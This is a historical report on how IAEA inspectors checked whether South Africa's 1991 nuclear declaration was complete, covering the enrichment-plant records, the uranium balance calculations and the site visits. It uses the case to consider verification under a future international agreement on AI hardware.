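# Verifying that a state has declared everything: South Africa's nuclear program and a future AI agreement

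## What South Africa gave up and what it had to declare

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Its government completed six between 1979 and 1989, took them apart in secret, and in July 1991 joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which every member except the five recognized nuclear powers promises not to have nuclear weapons. Membership required South Africa to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs. Under such an agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and admits inspectors. South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its uranium and where it was held, and the IAEA had to decide whether to believe it. If a state promised to give up advanced AI development and declare its computing hardware, future inspectors would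 face the same decision.

Checking that a list is complete is much harder than checking that its entries are correct. If one entry is an ingot of uranium in a particular safe, an inspector can confirm it by opening the safe, weighing the ingot and sending a sample to a laboratory. But examining that ingot can't reveal whether the list omits a second one in another safe. The inspector has to infer that from other evidence, such as how much uranium the country could have made and where it all went.

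IAEA staff call a declaration correct if the state really has what it lists, as described, and complete if the state left out nothing it should have declared. Former officials interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, an American government laboratory, remembered working out the two terms in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general. They argued over whether correctness already implied completeness and concluded that it did not.

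The distinction had become urgent because of Iraq. Iraq's safeguards agreement required it to declare all its nuclear material and facilities, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors confirmed that it had seriously breached that agreement. Robert Kelley, who inspected both Iraq and South Africa for the IAEA, gives the example in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) of a fertilizer plant that was also a major undeclared producer of refined uranium ore. Inspectors could not have found that plant by checking only what Iraq had listed.

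The definition of completeness covers only what a state "should have declared", so a list can be complete and still omit a great deal if no rule required the state to declare it. South Africa's list, for example, omitted an entire weapons program.

### Uranium, enriched and depleted

Natural uranium is almost all U-238. Only about 0.7 percent is the isotope U-235, the one that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in a uranium bomb. An enrichment plant takes in uranium and divides it into two streams, one with a larger share of U-235 and one with a smaller share. A single pass changes the share very little, so operators link many stages into what they call a cascade. The South African plants spun uranium gas, mixed with hydrogen, inside small fixed tubes from which the lighter and heavier fractions left by separate exits, as David Albright describes in ISIS's *South Africa's Secret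 Nuclear Weapons* (1994). (ISIS here is the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group.)

How far a plant enriches uranium depends on its intended use. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state corporation that ran the plants, gives the South African figures: 3.25 percent U-235 for the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, 45 percent for a research reactor called SAFARI, and about 80 percent for the first nuclear device. Weapons normally use more than 90 percent. The IAEA counts anything with 20 percent or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). A stock of HEU therefore does not by itself prove a weapons program, because the SAFARI reactor also ran on it.

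The other stream is depleted uranium, or tails. Plant managers tend to treat tails as nearly worthless, and South Africa's managers stored them in more than 270 cylinders without measuring the contents precisely. Tails still contain some U-235, and South Africa had so much of this material that the cylinders together held far more U-235 than the HEU did, which later made the accounting hard.

### The program and its end

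South African scientists began work on their own enrichment method in the 1960s. Prime Minister John Vorster told Parliament about it in July 1970 and stressed its peaceful uses. Construction of a pilot enrichment plant, the Y-Plant, began the next year beside the Pelindaba nuclear research center near Pretoria. The full cascade began running in March 1977, and the operators drew off the first small quantity of HEU in January 1978. The organization in charge became the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) in 1982. In this report, "AEC" also refers to its predecessors.

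South Africa also researched nuclear explosives in secret. The minister of mining approved the research in 1971, originally for civil engineering. Sources disagree about when it became a weapons program. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA inspectors' account, dates the change to 1974, when the prime minister approved a limited deterrent. Stumpf maintains that the aim stayed officially peaceful until about 1977. The date matters far more for understanding the country's motives than for determining how much uranium it had to account for.

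The AEC finished the first device in November 1979. In the same year the government gave the job of building weapons to Armscor, the state arms company, and left the AEC to supply the HEU. Armscor worked at a site known as the Circle, about 15 kilometers from Pelindaba. It completed a second device in December 1982 and four more between 1987 and 1989. In September 1985 the government limited the program to seven weapons. Armscor had already made the HEU core for the seventh when the government halted the program. That probably explains why accounts differ on the number of weapons. Kelley and ISIS both write of seven, while the IAEA counts six finished weapons and one unfinished.

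Some of the Y-Plant's uranium went into reactor fuel instead of weapons. The United States stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI reactor in the mid-1970s, and the AEC then made its own. In the second half of 1986 the plant also made test fuel for Koeberg, whose regular supply came from a second, much larger plant that made only low-enriched uranium. ISIS estimated that the Y-Plant produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 percent over its lifetime. Working only on weapon-grade material, it could have made perhaps 60 kilograms a year, roughly enough for one device. By these outside estimates, enough HEU for one hidden bomb would have been about 15 percent of everything the plant made at that level.

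F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and promptly asked for a plan to dismantle the weapons and join the NPT. He approved one in principle in November. The AEC stopped making HEU that month and closed the Y-Plant on 1 February 1990. On 26 February, de Klerk signed the written order to dismantle the devices, melt down their HEU and return it to the AEC. Stumpf, who chaired the committee that supervised the work, treats 26 February as the date the program officially ended.

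Officials could remove half of every weapon first, which would have disarmed the country quickly, or take the weapons apart one at a time. De Klerk chose the slower course, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), and so kept a deterrent until the last weapon was gone. The whole project stayed top secret. Because officials took the weapons apart one at a time, the HEU came back to the AEC in batches over nearly six months, and South Africa joined the NPT partway through.

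| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling of six devices and the unfinished seventh |
| July 1990 | Dismantling of the first device begins |
| 14 March 1991 | HEU starts to go back from Armscor to the AEC |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last HEU reaches the AEC, overnight |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa signs its safeguards agreement, which takes effect at once |
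| 20 September 1991 | The IAEA General Conference asks for verification of completeness |
| 30 September 1991 | Cut-off date: the list must describe the country's holdings as of this day |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa submits the list |
| November 1991 | Inspections begin |

(Barletta and Ellington put the submission of the list on 10 October. Stumpf and the IAEA both have 30 October.)

Stumpf told his audience in 1995 that South Africa had fully dismantled its deterrent before it joined the NPT, and attributed the same statement to de Klerk. The dates support a weaker claim, because Armscor still had HEU from the weapons program for eight weeks after accession. There may have been no assembled weapons left at accession, since Stumpf also describes the dismantling as "essentially complete" by the end of June, but the published chronology does not give the day the last core was removed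 from its casing. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, makes a more careful claim in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, where he dates the dismantling to before the safeguards agreement. The dates support that claim by a margin of ten days.

The list had to show what South Africa held in September, when the agreement took effect. By then, the HEU was back with the AEC as plain ingots, the equipment for melting and casting it had been moved there too, and Armscor had decontaminated the Circle.

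### What the law required on the list

Under IAEA rules, a state's first full declaration is called its initial report. South Africa's initial report listed 15 nuclear facilities and stores, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reproduces the list. The power company Eskom owned one, Koeberg, and the AEC owned the other 14, including the closed Y-Plant. Armscor owned none. The uranium inventory included the HEU from the weapons with the rest of the AEC's stock, several hundred kilograms in all, but did not record that any of it had been in weapons.

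Before 1991 South Africa had accepted inspection only at Koeberg, the SAFARI reactor and a laboratory for handling radioactive material. It had not joined the NPT, and Kelley judges that it broke no agreement by building weapons in plants it had no duty to declare. The agreement of September 1991 was of the type that the NPT requires from every member without nuclear weapons. An IAEA booklet explains that such agreements put all of a state's nuclear material under safeguards. South Africa had to state how much uranium it held at the time, in what form and where, but not where the HEU had come from or what it had been for.

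The same principle applied to buildings. ISIS points out that a state had to declare only the nuclear facilities that existed when it signed. South Africa could therefore leave out Building 5000 at Pelindaba, where AEC staff had once carried out an experiment for the weapons program, because it had been out of use for years. South Africa also didn't have to list two operating plants that processed uranium ore, or the material they produced. The agreement covered the plants, but the full reporting rules start at a later stage of the fuel cycle.

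The IAEA's member states wanted more than a routine check. On 18 September, two days after South Africa signed, Zaire submitted a draft resolution for the African Group, titled *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1991). The General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, adopted a revised version on 20 September, asking the agency's head to check "the completeness of the inventory", meaning the country's nuclear installations and material. Stumpf later argued that this wording covered only material and facilities, and so did not apply to a project that had ended before accession. He had an obvious interest in that reading, but it fits the text, and neither Kelley nor Albright, who both studied the program closely from outside the government, thinks that South Africa had a duty to reveal the project.

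Stumpf acknowledged that the inspectors needed more than the NPT required. The treaty's obligations apply from accession onward, he said, but in a country with a large nuclear industry somebody has to examine the past to make sure that no undeclared material has carried over. The stock on the cut-off date is whatever remains of all the uranium that the country ever produced or imported, after exports, use and losses, so an inspector has to reconstruct that history to judge whether the declared stock is too small. The IAEA therefore treated correctness and completeness as separate tasks. Its inspectors measured the declared material as they would in any new member state, while a team of senior staff tried to establish what the enrichment plants had produced and whether any site was missing from the declaration.

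South Africa could have made this easier by telling the team about the weapons at the start. The government considered doing so when it joined the NPT but decided against it. Stumpf gave ISIS two reasons. The government feared that an admission would bring confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq, where a defeated government had to let inspectors go anywhere and question anyone. Political strife as apartheid ended also made the program difficult to acknowledge. Both reasons are plausible, but they come from a senior official who had helped keep the secret, and he gave them after it was out. The government stayed silent for almost 17 months after the initial report, until de Klerk told Parliament in March 1993. Throughout that time, the IAEA was accounting for the declared material, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014).

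### The terms an AI declaration would use

A state giving up frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, would have to declare different kinds of things. AI chips are specialized processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Data centers are the buildings that house the chips, along with their power supply and cooling. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Model weights are the file of numbers that constitutes a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. No state has agreed to give up frontier development, and none has to give international inspectors a list of its chips, data centers or weights.

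## Plant records and uranium measurements

All of South Africa's HEU came from the Y-Plant, so the inspectors had only one plant's HEU output to reconstruct. But the plant had closed before they arrived, and its managers had not kept their records with such an audit in mind.

About a dozen people worked on the material records and uranium measurements in 1993, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020). The inspectors estimated the plant's output in two ways. They added up the U-235 that had entered and left the plant, and they calculated from its logs how much enrichment it could have done. Both estimates relied on records that the AEC supplied, so the inspectors also had to decide how far to trust those records.

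### Fifteen years of records

The AEC first offered the Y-Plant's operating records. The IAEA team did not think these were enough, and the AEC then agreed to add the plant's accounts and electricity consumption, the records of the larger plant that supplied Koeberg (the Z-Plant), the history of all uranium flows including imports, and its own yearly figures for uranium it could not account for.

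Safeguards agreements require a state to keep plant records for only five years, but fortunately many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. If the AEC had thrown out everything older than five years, the inspectors would have had no records from before about 1986, by which time South Africa had already finished two of its six weapons.

In 1992 the team checked randomly selected records for consistency and closely read those from periods when output had changed. It compared registers of uranium fed in and drawn off, notes of transfers to other plants, logs of which stages were running, and records of electricity use. Enrichment takes a lot of power, so anyone hiding a production run would have had to falsify the power figures as well as the product register. The team found that the records agreed with one another and with the declared output.

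The electricity figures went back only to 1980, so the team lacked this check for the first year and a half of HEU production, when the plant made the uranium for the first device. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen mixed into it and the plant stopped. It restarted in April 1980 but produced no HEU until July 1981. A long stoppage is an obvious time to run the plant secretly, and the electricity figures covered all but the first few months of this one.

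To check whether the papers were forged, the inspectors took a few samples out of the country with the AEC's permission and gave them to the FBI and to agencies elsewhere. One inspector recalled in the PNNL interviews that all of the agencies arrived at the right dates. Another inspector, identified there only as Rich, had never doubted the records. After reading them for a while, he began to recognize the habits of individual record keepers, and he did not think anyone could fake those. Dating the ink can't prove that an operator wrote down the true number, but an operator who entered a false figure in 1983 to deceive inspectors would have had to do so before anyone expected them. A missing logbook seems a more realistic worry, and comparing the records with other plants' books gave some protection against that.

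The team also traced the HEU after it left the Y-Plant. From the accounts of the plants that turned it into metal and fuel, they concluded that the HEU on the list was consistent with what those plants had received. The AEC had blended some of the HEU with less enriched uranium to make fuel for Koeberg. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright 2015) puts the blended amount at almost 170 kilograms of HEU, of which 92 kilograms were 90 percent enriched. A false claim of blending could therefore have hidden the loss of enough HEU for a weapon, but the records the inspectors examined supported the AEC's account.

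The AEC withheld one set of papers from the team, the shipping documents for uranium it had bought outside safeguards, because it wanted to protect the suppliers. Imports matter because a plant that starts from partly enriched uranium can make more HEU with the same effort. The team analyzed samples and found no evidence that the AEC had fed imported low-enriched uranium into either plant. It had to rely on the AEC's own records for the quantities imported.

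### The uranium balance

Enrichment neither creates nor destroys U-235, so apart from losses, all the U-235 that enters a plant leaves in the product or the tails. An inspector who knows the feed and the tails can therefore calculate the product. The IAEA made this calculation for the Y-Plant but published no quantities. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published his own calculation in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994). An inspector could make a similar calculation for AI chips.

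Let F be the mass of the feed, H the HEU, K the low-enriched uranium made for Koeberg and T the tails, and let the small letters stand for the share of U-235 in each. Total uranium and U-235 must both balance:

F = H + K + T

fF = hH + kK + tT

Replacing F in the second line with H + K + T and solving for the U-235 in the HEU gives:

hH = [h / (h − f)] × [(f − t)T − (k − f)K]

For HEU enriched to 90 percent, h / (h − f) is 1.008, close enough to 1 to ignore. The Koeberg term is fairly small. That leaves (f − t)T, the U-235 extracted per kilogram of tails multiplied by the mass of the tails.

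The AEC had made public the share of U-235 in the feed, 0.711 percent, and in the tails, which averaged 0.456 percent with a standard deviation of 0.071. Cochran obtained the mass of the tails, 370,643 kilograms, from sources he did not name. A metric ton of natural uranium contains 7.11 kilograms of U-235, and an average ton of these tails contained 4.56. The plant had therefore extracted 2.55 kilograms for every ton of tails, or about 945 kilograms altogether.

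Not all of that went into HEU for weapons. The plant also made reactor fuel, and during each start-up it discharged tails for months before it yielded any product. Cochran divided the tails like this:

| What the plant was doing | Tails (kg) | U-235 in the product (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up, twice | 37,000 | none |
| Making 45 percent HEU for SAFARI | 13,895 | 36 |
| Making 3.25 percent uranium for Koeberg | 24,711 | 81 |
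| Making HEU for weapons, all counted as 90 percent | 295,038 | 758 |

The last row corresponds to 843 kilograms of 90 percent HEU. Outsiders estimated all these totals, since South Africa published none, and some of the inputs are little better than guesses. Cochran did not know how long uranium took to pass through a stage of the plant, so he could give the start-up tails only to within 16,000 kilograms. His draft from the previous October, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1993), had allowed just 15,000 kilograms for both start-ups together.

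A much larger error came from the poorly measured tails. Cochran counts about 600 cylinders of tails, while Stumpf gives 270 or more. Operators had filled each cylinder in layers, typically five or six, and the U-235 share in the tails varied from 0.2 to 0.6 percent over the plant's life, so a sample from one layer could be far from the cylinder's average.

A standard deviation of 0.071 percent sounds small. It amounts to 0.71 kilograms of U-235 per ton, though, and there were 371 tons:

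uncertainty in hH ≈ T × uncertainty in t = 370,643 × 0.00071 = 263 kg

Two standard deviations, the usual 95 percent margin, come to 526 kilograms. The AEC had published that figure as the uncertainty in its calculated HEU, and by Cochran's arithmetic the tails account for practically all of it. (His abstract gives 256 kilograms, which does not fit his equations.) The calculated U-235 in the HEU was thus 758 kilograms, plus or minus 526. Cochran allowed up to 60 kilograms of 90 percent HEU per weapon, which contains 54 kilograms of U-235. At that amount, the margin of error alone was enough for almost ten weapons.

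The shortfall that worried people was much smaller. The AEC had said that 526 kilograms was more than five times the "actual discrepancy". Cochran inferred that the declared HEU fell short of the calculated amount by less than 105 kilograms of U-235. He thought the shortfall was probably above 88 kilograms, since the AEC had not said "more than six times", but he conceded that it could be less. He estimated that this was enough for about two weapons. The shortfall would disappear if the tails averaged 0.48 percent U-235 instead of 0.456 percent, a difference of well under half a standard deviation.

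### What the plant could have made

Rich, the enrichment inspector, said in his PNNL interview that "you couldn't do any U235 balance," and he blamed the tails. The IAEA did calculate one, so he presumably meant that it was too imprecise to rely on. He estimated the HEU from the plant's capacity instead.

Engineers express an enrichment plant's capacity in separative work units, which measure the effort of splitting uranium into a richer and a poorer stream. The work a plant does in a day depends mainly on how many of its stages are running and how well. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an account by three of the IAEA officials involved, describes the records that made the estimate possible. For each day, the inspectors could look up which separation modules were available, how much uranium went in, and the quantity and enrichment of what came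 out.

The inspectors, who reconstructed the plant's output with hand calculators, then had to allow for losses. According to the IAEA, some uranium reacted chemically inside the plant and never reached the product, and the AEC supplied technical reports on losses specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials. Long periods without HEU production also reduced the estimated total. In Cochran's chronology, the plant spent 27 months partly built, 25 months starting up without yielding HEU, eight months shut down and six months making Koeberg fuel. That left about 115 months for HEU out of some 15 years.

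This estimate did not depend on the U-235 content of the tails cylinders, so it avoided the weakness that had ruined the balance. Rich said he learned the declared figure only after stating his own. That matters because estimating losses takes judgment, and an inspector who knew the declared figure could have drifted toward it without meaning to.

But the inspectors learned how the process worked from the AEC. Rich said that without help from the people who had run the plant and the scientists who had studied its chemical problems, "we would've had no chance". If those people had exaggerated the losses, the estimated output would have been too low, and a hidden stock could have gone undetected. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they did, and the technical reports were written while the plant was still running. Even so, the capacity estimate depended more on the AEC than on the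 tails.

The precision of the inspectors' estimate is also unknown, because the IAEA gave no margin of error. On Cochran's figures, a kilogram of 90 percent HEU took about 158 units of separative work, so a 60-kilogram weapon would have taken about 9,500, or 6 percent of the Y-Plant's lifetime work. To rule out one hidden weapon, the estimate had to be accurate to within 6 percent. Matthew Sharp of the US State Department used a margin of 10 percent when he modeled plants of this kind. Ten percent of the Y-Plant's lifetime work would have made about one and a half weapons. In *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* (2013), he thought that inspectors probably could not derive a capacity that precisely from records they could not verify, though they might confirm that all the surviving records were consistent with a figure that precise.

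### What changed between 1992 and 1993

In a September 1992 report, the IAEA described "apparent" discrepancies in the U-235 balances of both enrichment plants but said it had found "no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. These findings are compatible because the declared stock matched the plants' books, and the team thought poor measurement of the tails might explain why the balances did not quite close. But "no evidence" was only weak support for the claim that the inventory was complete, given how much HEU the balances could have missed.

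The team received the AEC's own yearly figures for unaccounted-for uranium but left them out of its evaluation because they were not useful. Plant managers had been unwilling to interrupt production to drain equipment and measure what was in it, and they had lacked instruments for measuring uranium still inside the process.

Members of the team made four more visits over the following year and re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown. The Y-Plant's discrepancy shrank substantially. Baeckmann and colleagues single out the records of HEU that the AEC had recovered after the plant closed. This makes sense, because HEU left in pipes, filters and traps would be missing from a count of product drawn off during operation and look like a shortfall. The inspectors also completed the day-by-day study of capacity.

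In September 1993 the IAEA said it was "reasonable to conclude" both that the Y-Plant's products and tails were consistent with its feed and that the amount of HEU the plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared. In 1992 the agency had only failed to find a contradiction, but now it had its own estimate that agreed with the declaration. It did not say how large the discrepancy had been or how much of it was left.

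In the Belfer Center chapter, Heinonen instead attributes the 1993 result to counting previously unreported HEU from the weapons program. That is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's report, which compared the plant's capacity with the amounts in the original declaration and found that the weapons HEU was already under safeguards when the agreement took effect.

The Z-Plant's discrepancy was still unresolved in 1993 because the inspectors had given it lower priority. When they reconstructed the plant's daily operation, they found a period when the operating records showed far more U-235 going into the tails store than the accounts did. Samples of the stored tails showed that the operators' figures were closer to the truth and that the accountants had entered inaccurate nominal values. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy. The Z-Plant never made HEU, so this does not directly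 prove anything about the Y-Plant, but it is a case where missing U-235 turned out to be in the tails.

South Africa's original list also needed corrections. Baeckmann and colleagues mention errors that inspectors found, estimates that operators replaced with measurements, and material recovered while the AEC was decontaminating equipment. Albright estimates that the Y-Plant made about 993 kilograms of HEU of all grades. He says South Africa had put the figure at about 921 kilograms in 1991, and the AEC recovered, identified or measured the other 70 or so after the plant closed. Much of this was scrap, powder and residue, with an average enrichment of about 42 percent. More HEU was in waste drums, thousands of which stood on a hill at Pelindaba. Inspectors measured some of them to help close the material balance, but they could not draw a proper random sample because there were cobras and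 the drums in the back rows were hard to reach.

So the first list was, strictly speaking, incomplete. The known omissions look like careless record-keeping rather than concealment, because the omitted material was scattered, low-grade and hard to recover.

### Cochran's objection

The IAEA's 1993 report did not satisfy Cochran. In a draft he finished a month later, he still held that only South Africa knew whether the missing U-235 was in the tails or in a hidden stock of HEU. The AEC had implied that better measurements would clear it. Cochran replied that, statistically, a better measurement could move the average either way. If the tails contained less U-235 than the AEC thought, the gap would grow. He wanted the IAEA or the United States to measure the tails properly, and noted that South Africa had offered to have this done.

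Stumpf blamed the difficulty on the tails, which the AEC had neither mixed nor analyzed to the standard that safeguards later required. The IAEA then spent 21 months comparing the operating records with the declared output and reached a positive verdict. The agency's own answer was similar and relied mainly on the capacity study.

Cochran was right about the balance. Its error is 526 kilograms, so it can't show whether 100 kilograms are in a waste cylinder or missing, and a gap that size is unremarkable. Cochran also didn't have the daily logs that the inspectors had. The logs are the better evidence, because someone hiding two weapons' worth of HEU would have had to conceal more than a tenth of the plant's lifetime work. South Africa's offer to remeasure the tails also counts a little in its favor, since remeasuring them could have exposed hidden HEU.

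Albright's later figures also support South Africa's declaration, though less strongly than they first appear to. His total contains 677 kilograms of U-235, which is closer to the 662 that Cochran thought South Africa had declared than to the 758 that Cochran calculated from the tails. But the two men counted slightly different things, and Albright relied on information about South Africa's stocks from the early 1990s, so his total is not an independent test of the declaration.

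The combined evidence makes a hidden stock of several weapons very unlikely, but it does not rule out a single weapon. Outsiders can't reduce this uncertainty further because the IAEA published no quantities and, according to Kelley, has lost most of its detailed records of the 1993 visits.

### Nuclear archaeology

Tails can provide information about a plant's past that the balance doesn't use. They contain traces of U-234, an isotope lighter than U-235 that makes up about 0.0055 percent of natural uranium. A cascade that removes U-235 from the tails also removes U-234. If two plants left the same share of U-235 in their tails, the one that enriched its product more highly left less U-234. Reconstructing past production from physical traces like this is called nuclear archaeology. For plutonium, researchers measure the radioactive products that neutrons leave in a reactor's structure. Sharp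 studied how nuclear archaeology would work for enrichment plants.

He describes a simple plant by nine quantities, which are the mass, U-235 share and U-234 share of each of the feed, product and tails. Total uranium, U-235 and U-234 must each balance, which gives three equations, and the physics of separation gives two more. An inspector who can establish four of the quantities can therefore calculate the other five. For example, an inspector who knows the feed can calculate the enrichment of an unseen product by measuring both isotopes in the tails.

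The method works best when a state says it made only reactor fuel. Sharp simulated tails from enriching uranium to 4 percent and to 93 percent, and tried to tell them apart without knowing exactly how much U-234 had been in the feed. That amount varies from mine to mine, and there are two published estimates of the range. He could tell the two kinds of tails apart every time with the narrower estimate, but with the wider one he misclassified about a quarter of the cases, mistaking each kind for the other.

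South Africa had already admitted making HEU. The dispute was over how much, and the method is weaker at determining that. Sharp calculates that tails measurements accurate to 0.1 percent would give the mass of 90 percent enriched product to within 13 percent. On Cochran's figure of 758 kilograms, that error is about 100 kilograms of U-235, as large as the gap in dispute, although repeated measurements would reduce it. The calculation also assumes that the inspector knows the isotopic composition of the feed. In 1980 more than 20 South African mines were producing uranium, only a small part of which went to the Y-Plant. The AEC had also used imported natural uranium until 1979. Without knowing the feed's composition, an inspector could check whether the tails were consistent with the declared amount of HEU but could not calculate that amount from them.

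Laboratories can also date tails, because uranium leaves a cascade free of its decay products, which then accumulate at a known rate. Sharp thinks laboratories could date a well-mixed cylinder from a 20-year-old program to within about a week. South Africa's cylinders were not well mixed, and he warns that getting a usable sample from one may be very difficult.

If dating did work, it would make cheating much harder. Sharp considers a state that hides 55 kilograms of HEU from a plant like South Africa's. Producing that much would take roughly a year and leave about 30 tons of tails. If the state removed that year's production from its records but kept the tails, inspectors would find cylinders from a time when the plant was supposedly idle. If it hid the tails too, they would find no cylinders from that year, and the state would have to falsify its electricity and feed records and keep everyone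 who had worked there quiet. It could claim that the plant had spent the year making reactor fuel, but it would then have to explain where several tons of fuel had gone.

Diverting a little uranium every year is the hardest scheme to catch, but Sharp argues that the plant's capacity would limit it. If inspectors knew the capacity to within 10 percent, South Africa could have diverted only about 5 kilograms a year, or 35 kilograms over seven years. That is less than the 55 kilograms it needed for the simple gun-type design it actually built. However, Cochran estimated that a more advanced implosion weapon would need just 12.5 kilograms of U-235, so 35 kilograms of weapon-grade HEU would be enough for two. South African engineers were studying implosion when the program ended but never built an implosion weapon.

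Sharp's plants are idealized, and he did not model South Africa's unusual process. He doubts that the tails could verify production at all for the American and Soviet programs. The American plants that made HEU took in uranium that another plant had already enriched, some of it previously used in reactors. All three American plants later ran large amounts of their tails through the cascades again to extract more U-235. Manufacturers turned some of the remaining tails into munitions. By 2008 the United States had also built two plants to convert the half million tons it still had into a more stable oxide, which would make the tails very difficult to date. Sharp recommends measuring tails before anyone reprocesses them, and recording the isotopes of feed and tails while a plant is running.

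## Site visits, interviews and the 1993 disclosure

The IAEA could work out from plant records how much HEU the AEC had made, but inspectors had to visit sites to look for buildings that South Africa had left off its list. Between December 1991 and August 1992, the team of senior staff met AEC officials three times in South Africa and twice in Vienna. By the IAEA's count, the team visited nine of the 15 declared facilities and 11 places that were not on the declaration. Most of the 11 were laboratories, workshops and stores at Pelindaba. At least two, a disused building at Pelindaba and an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, had been part of the weapons program. The inspectors went inside buildings at both places and reported nothing amiss.

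### Building 5000 and Vastrap

Building 5000 is a tall gray building in a valley away from the main Pelindaba complex. Western intelligence had told the IAEA about it, according to ISIS, and the team asked to see it. The AEC said its Reactor Development Group had used the building as a "general purpose critical facility", a place where physicists bring pieces of uranium together until they can just sustain a chain reaction. It said it had disbanded the group several years earlier and abandoned the facility in the early 1980s. The team saw an unoccupied building with some redundant equipment and a little radioactive waste from elsewhere on the site, which fitted the AEC's account.

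Most of this was true, but the AEC did not mention that the same group had designed the bomb. Kelley describes how, around 1979, AEC engineers stacked plates of 80 percent enriched uranium into a rough sphere weighing 35 kilograms, surrounded it with steel and measured how it behaved as it approached a chain reaction. They wanted to check the computer programs that predicted how the weapon would perform. Reactor physicists do similar experiments, so the building could have served either purpose, but the words "general purpose" were misleading. An AEC official later said that nobody loaded HEU there again after the first test, even for civilian work.

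In the mid-1970s South Africa's AEC sank two shafts for underground nuclear tests at Vastrap, a range in the Kalahari. One was nearly 400 meters deep and the other a little over 200. The AEC planned a rehearsal for August 1977 with a device that contained no HEU. A Soviet satellite detected the preparations, Western governments objected, and the AEC shut the site down. No nuclear test ever took place there.

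About ten years later, the government wanted to know how quickly it could carry out a test, so Armscor had to find out whether the shafts were still usable. According to ISIS, Armscor built a shed over one of them, pumped out the water and lowered a probe. Pouring the water onto the desert floor might have revealed the work, so the crew took it away in containers while the military held target practice as cover. In *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), Frank Pabian, who followed the program for the US Department of Energy for more than 20 years, dates the shed to September and October 1988, although Armscor's first press releases had said 1987. Reporters who visited after the program became public found fiberglass models of tanks scattered around the range, presumably to fool satellites.

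The 1992 team asked to visit Vastrap after receiving information about it. They found a square building of corrugated metal, about 20 meters wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor at one side. The team's hosts said that the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. Kelley remembers the building being passed off as a garage, with a stand for draining engine oil that hid the top of the shaft. The stand was probably the concrete ramp. He dates the visit to 1993, but the IAEA had already described the building in September 1992, and a cover story would have been pointless after the government admitted the program in March 1993.

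### How an accurate report missed the program

The team wrote that it had found no evidence that Vastrap "has been or is being used for the testing of nuclear explosive devices". This was correct, because nobody had tested one there. But South Africa had prepared the site for such tests, and most readers would have taken the statement to mean that the site had no connection with nuclear testing.

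The rest of the 1992 report has the same weakness. A former bomb workshop with no uranium left in it did not belong on the inventory the team was checking, so the team could correctly say that it had no evidence of a missing facility. The AEC also told the team that it had once chosen a site near Mossel Bay for a research reactor and later dropped the project. The team did not visit the site because the AEC said it had built nothing there. In 1993 the team learned that the planned reactor, at Gouriqua, was also meant to be able to produce plutonium and tritium for the weapons program.

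The inspectors suspected more than their report suggests. ISIS says that they began to suspect a weapons program soon after inspections started in 1991, because the AEC had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, said in his PNNL interview that nobody would make that much HEU just to fuel the SAFARI reactor. He was relieved when South Africa admitted the program, "because otherwise we would have to say it". The IAEA is not allowed to publish confidential information from inspections, and the South African government insisted on strict secrecy. The agency therefore published its finding about the inventory but not that the inventory implied a weapons program.

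But the inspectors could not work out from suspicion alone where to look. They had asked to see Building 5000 and Vastrap because someone had told them about both. The Circle, where Armscor built five of the six weapons and eventually stored all six, does not appear among the places they visited in 1992, and they said they had seen everywhere they asked to see. Armscor had put the Circle in a hollow in the middle of a vehicle-testing ground, and ISIS thinks foreign intelligence services never noticed it.

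Armscor had also prepared for a visit. Once the last HEU had left, its staff removed walls in the main uranium area, broke up the concrete floor and cleaned until radiation fell to the background level. One official said they wanted to be able to plausibly deny that the program had existed. Even so, a visit in 1992 might have been worthwhile, because the Circle still had its high-security vaults and explosives test cells when inspectors arrived in 1993, and a weapons engineer would have wondered what they were for.

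Inspectors can also look for traces of past work through environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces and search the dust for microscopic particles of uranium. The IAEA recorded in 1992 that the team took samples in and around Pelindaba and the Kalahari site, including both suspect buildings, but gave no results. Kelley says sampling "played almost no role in South Africa". Both accounts can be true if the inspectors took samples but based no published conclusion on them.

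Samples could not have settled much. The device prepared for Vastrap in 1977 contained no HEU, so the shed would not have contained HEU dust. Pelindaba had handled enriched uranium for years, much of it for reactors, so a stray particle there proved little. Kelley recalls that HEU unexpectedly turned up at a firing site. Inspectors traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural uranium and HEU and had contaminated one with the other. Samples would have been most revealing at the Circle, because South Africa had not declared any nuclear work there, but by the time inspectors reached it, Armscor had cleaned it and the government had admitted what it was.

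### What de Klerk disclosed

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament about the six devices and the unfinished seventh, and said that South Africa had dismantled them all before it joined the NPT. Two members of the IAEA team happened to be at the AEC that day, following up on the uranium figures. The next day they made a preliminary visit to some of the main weapons facilities.

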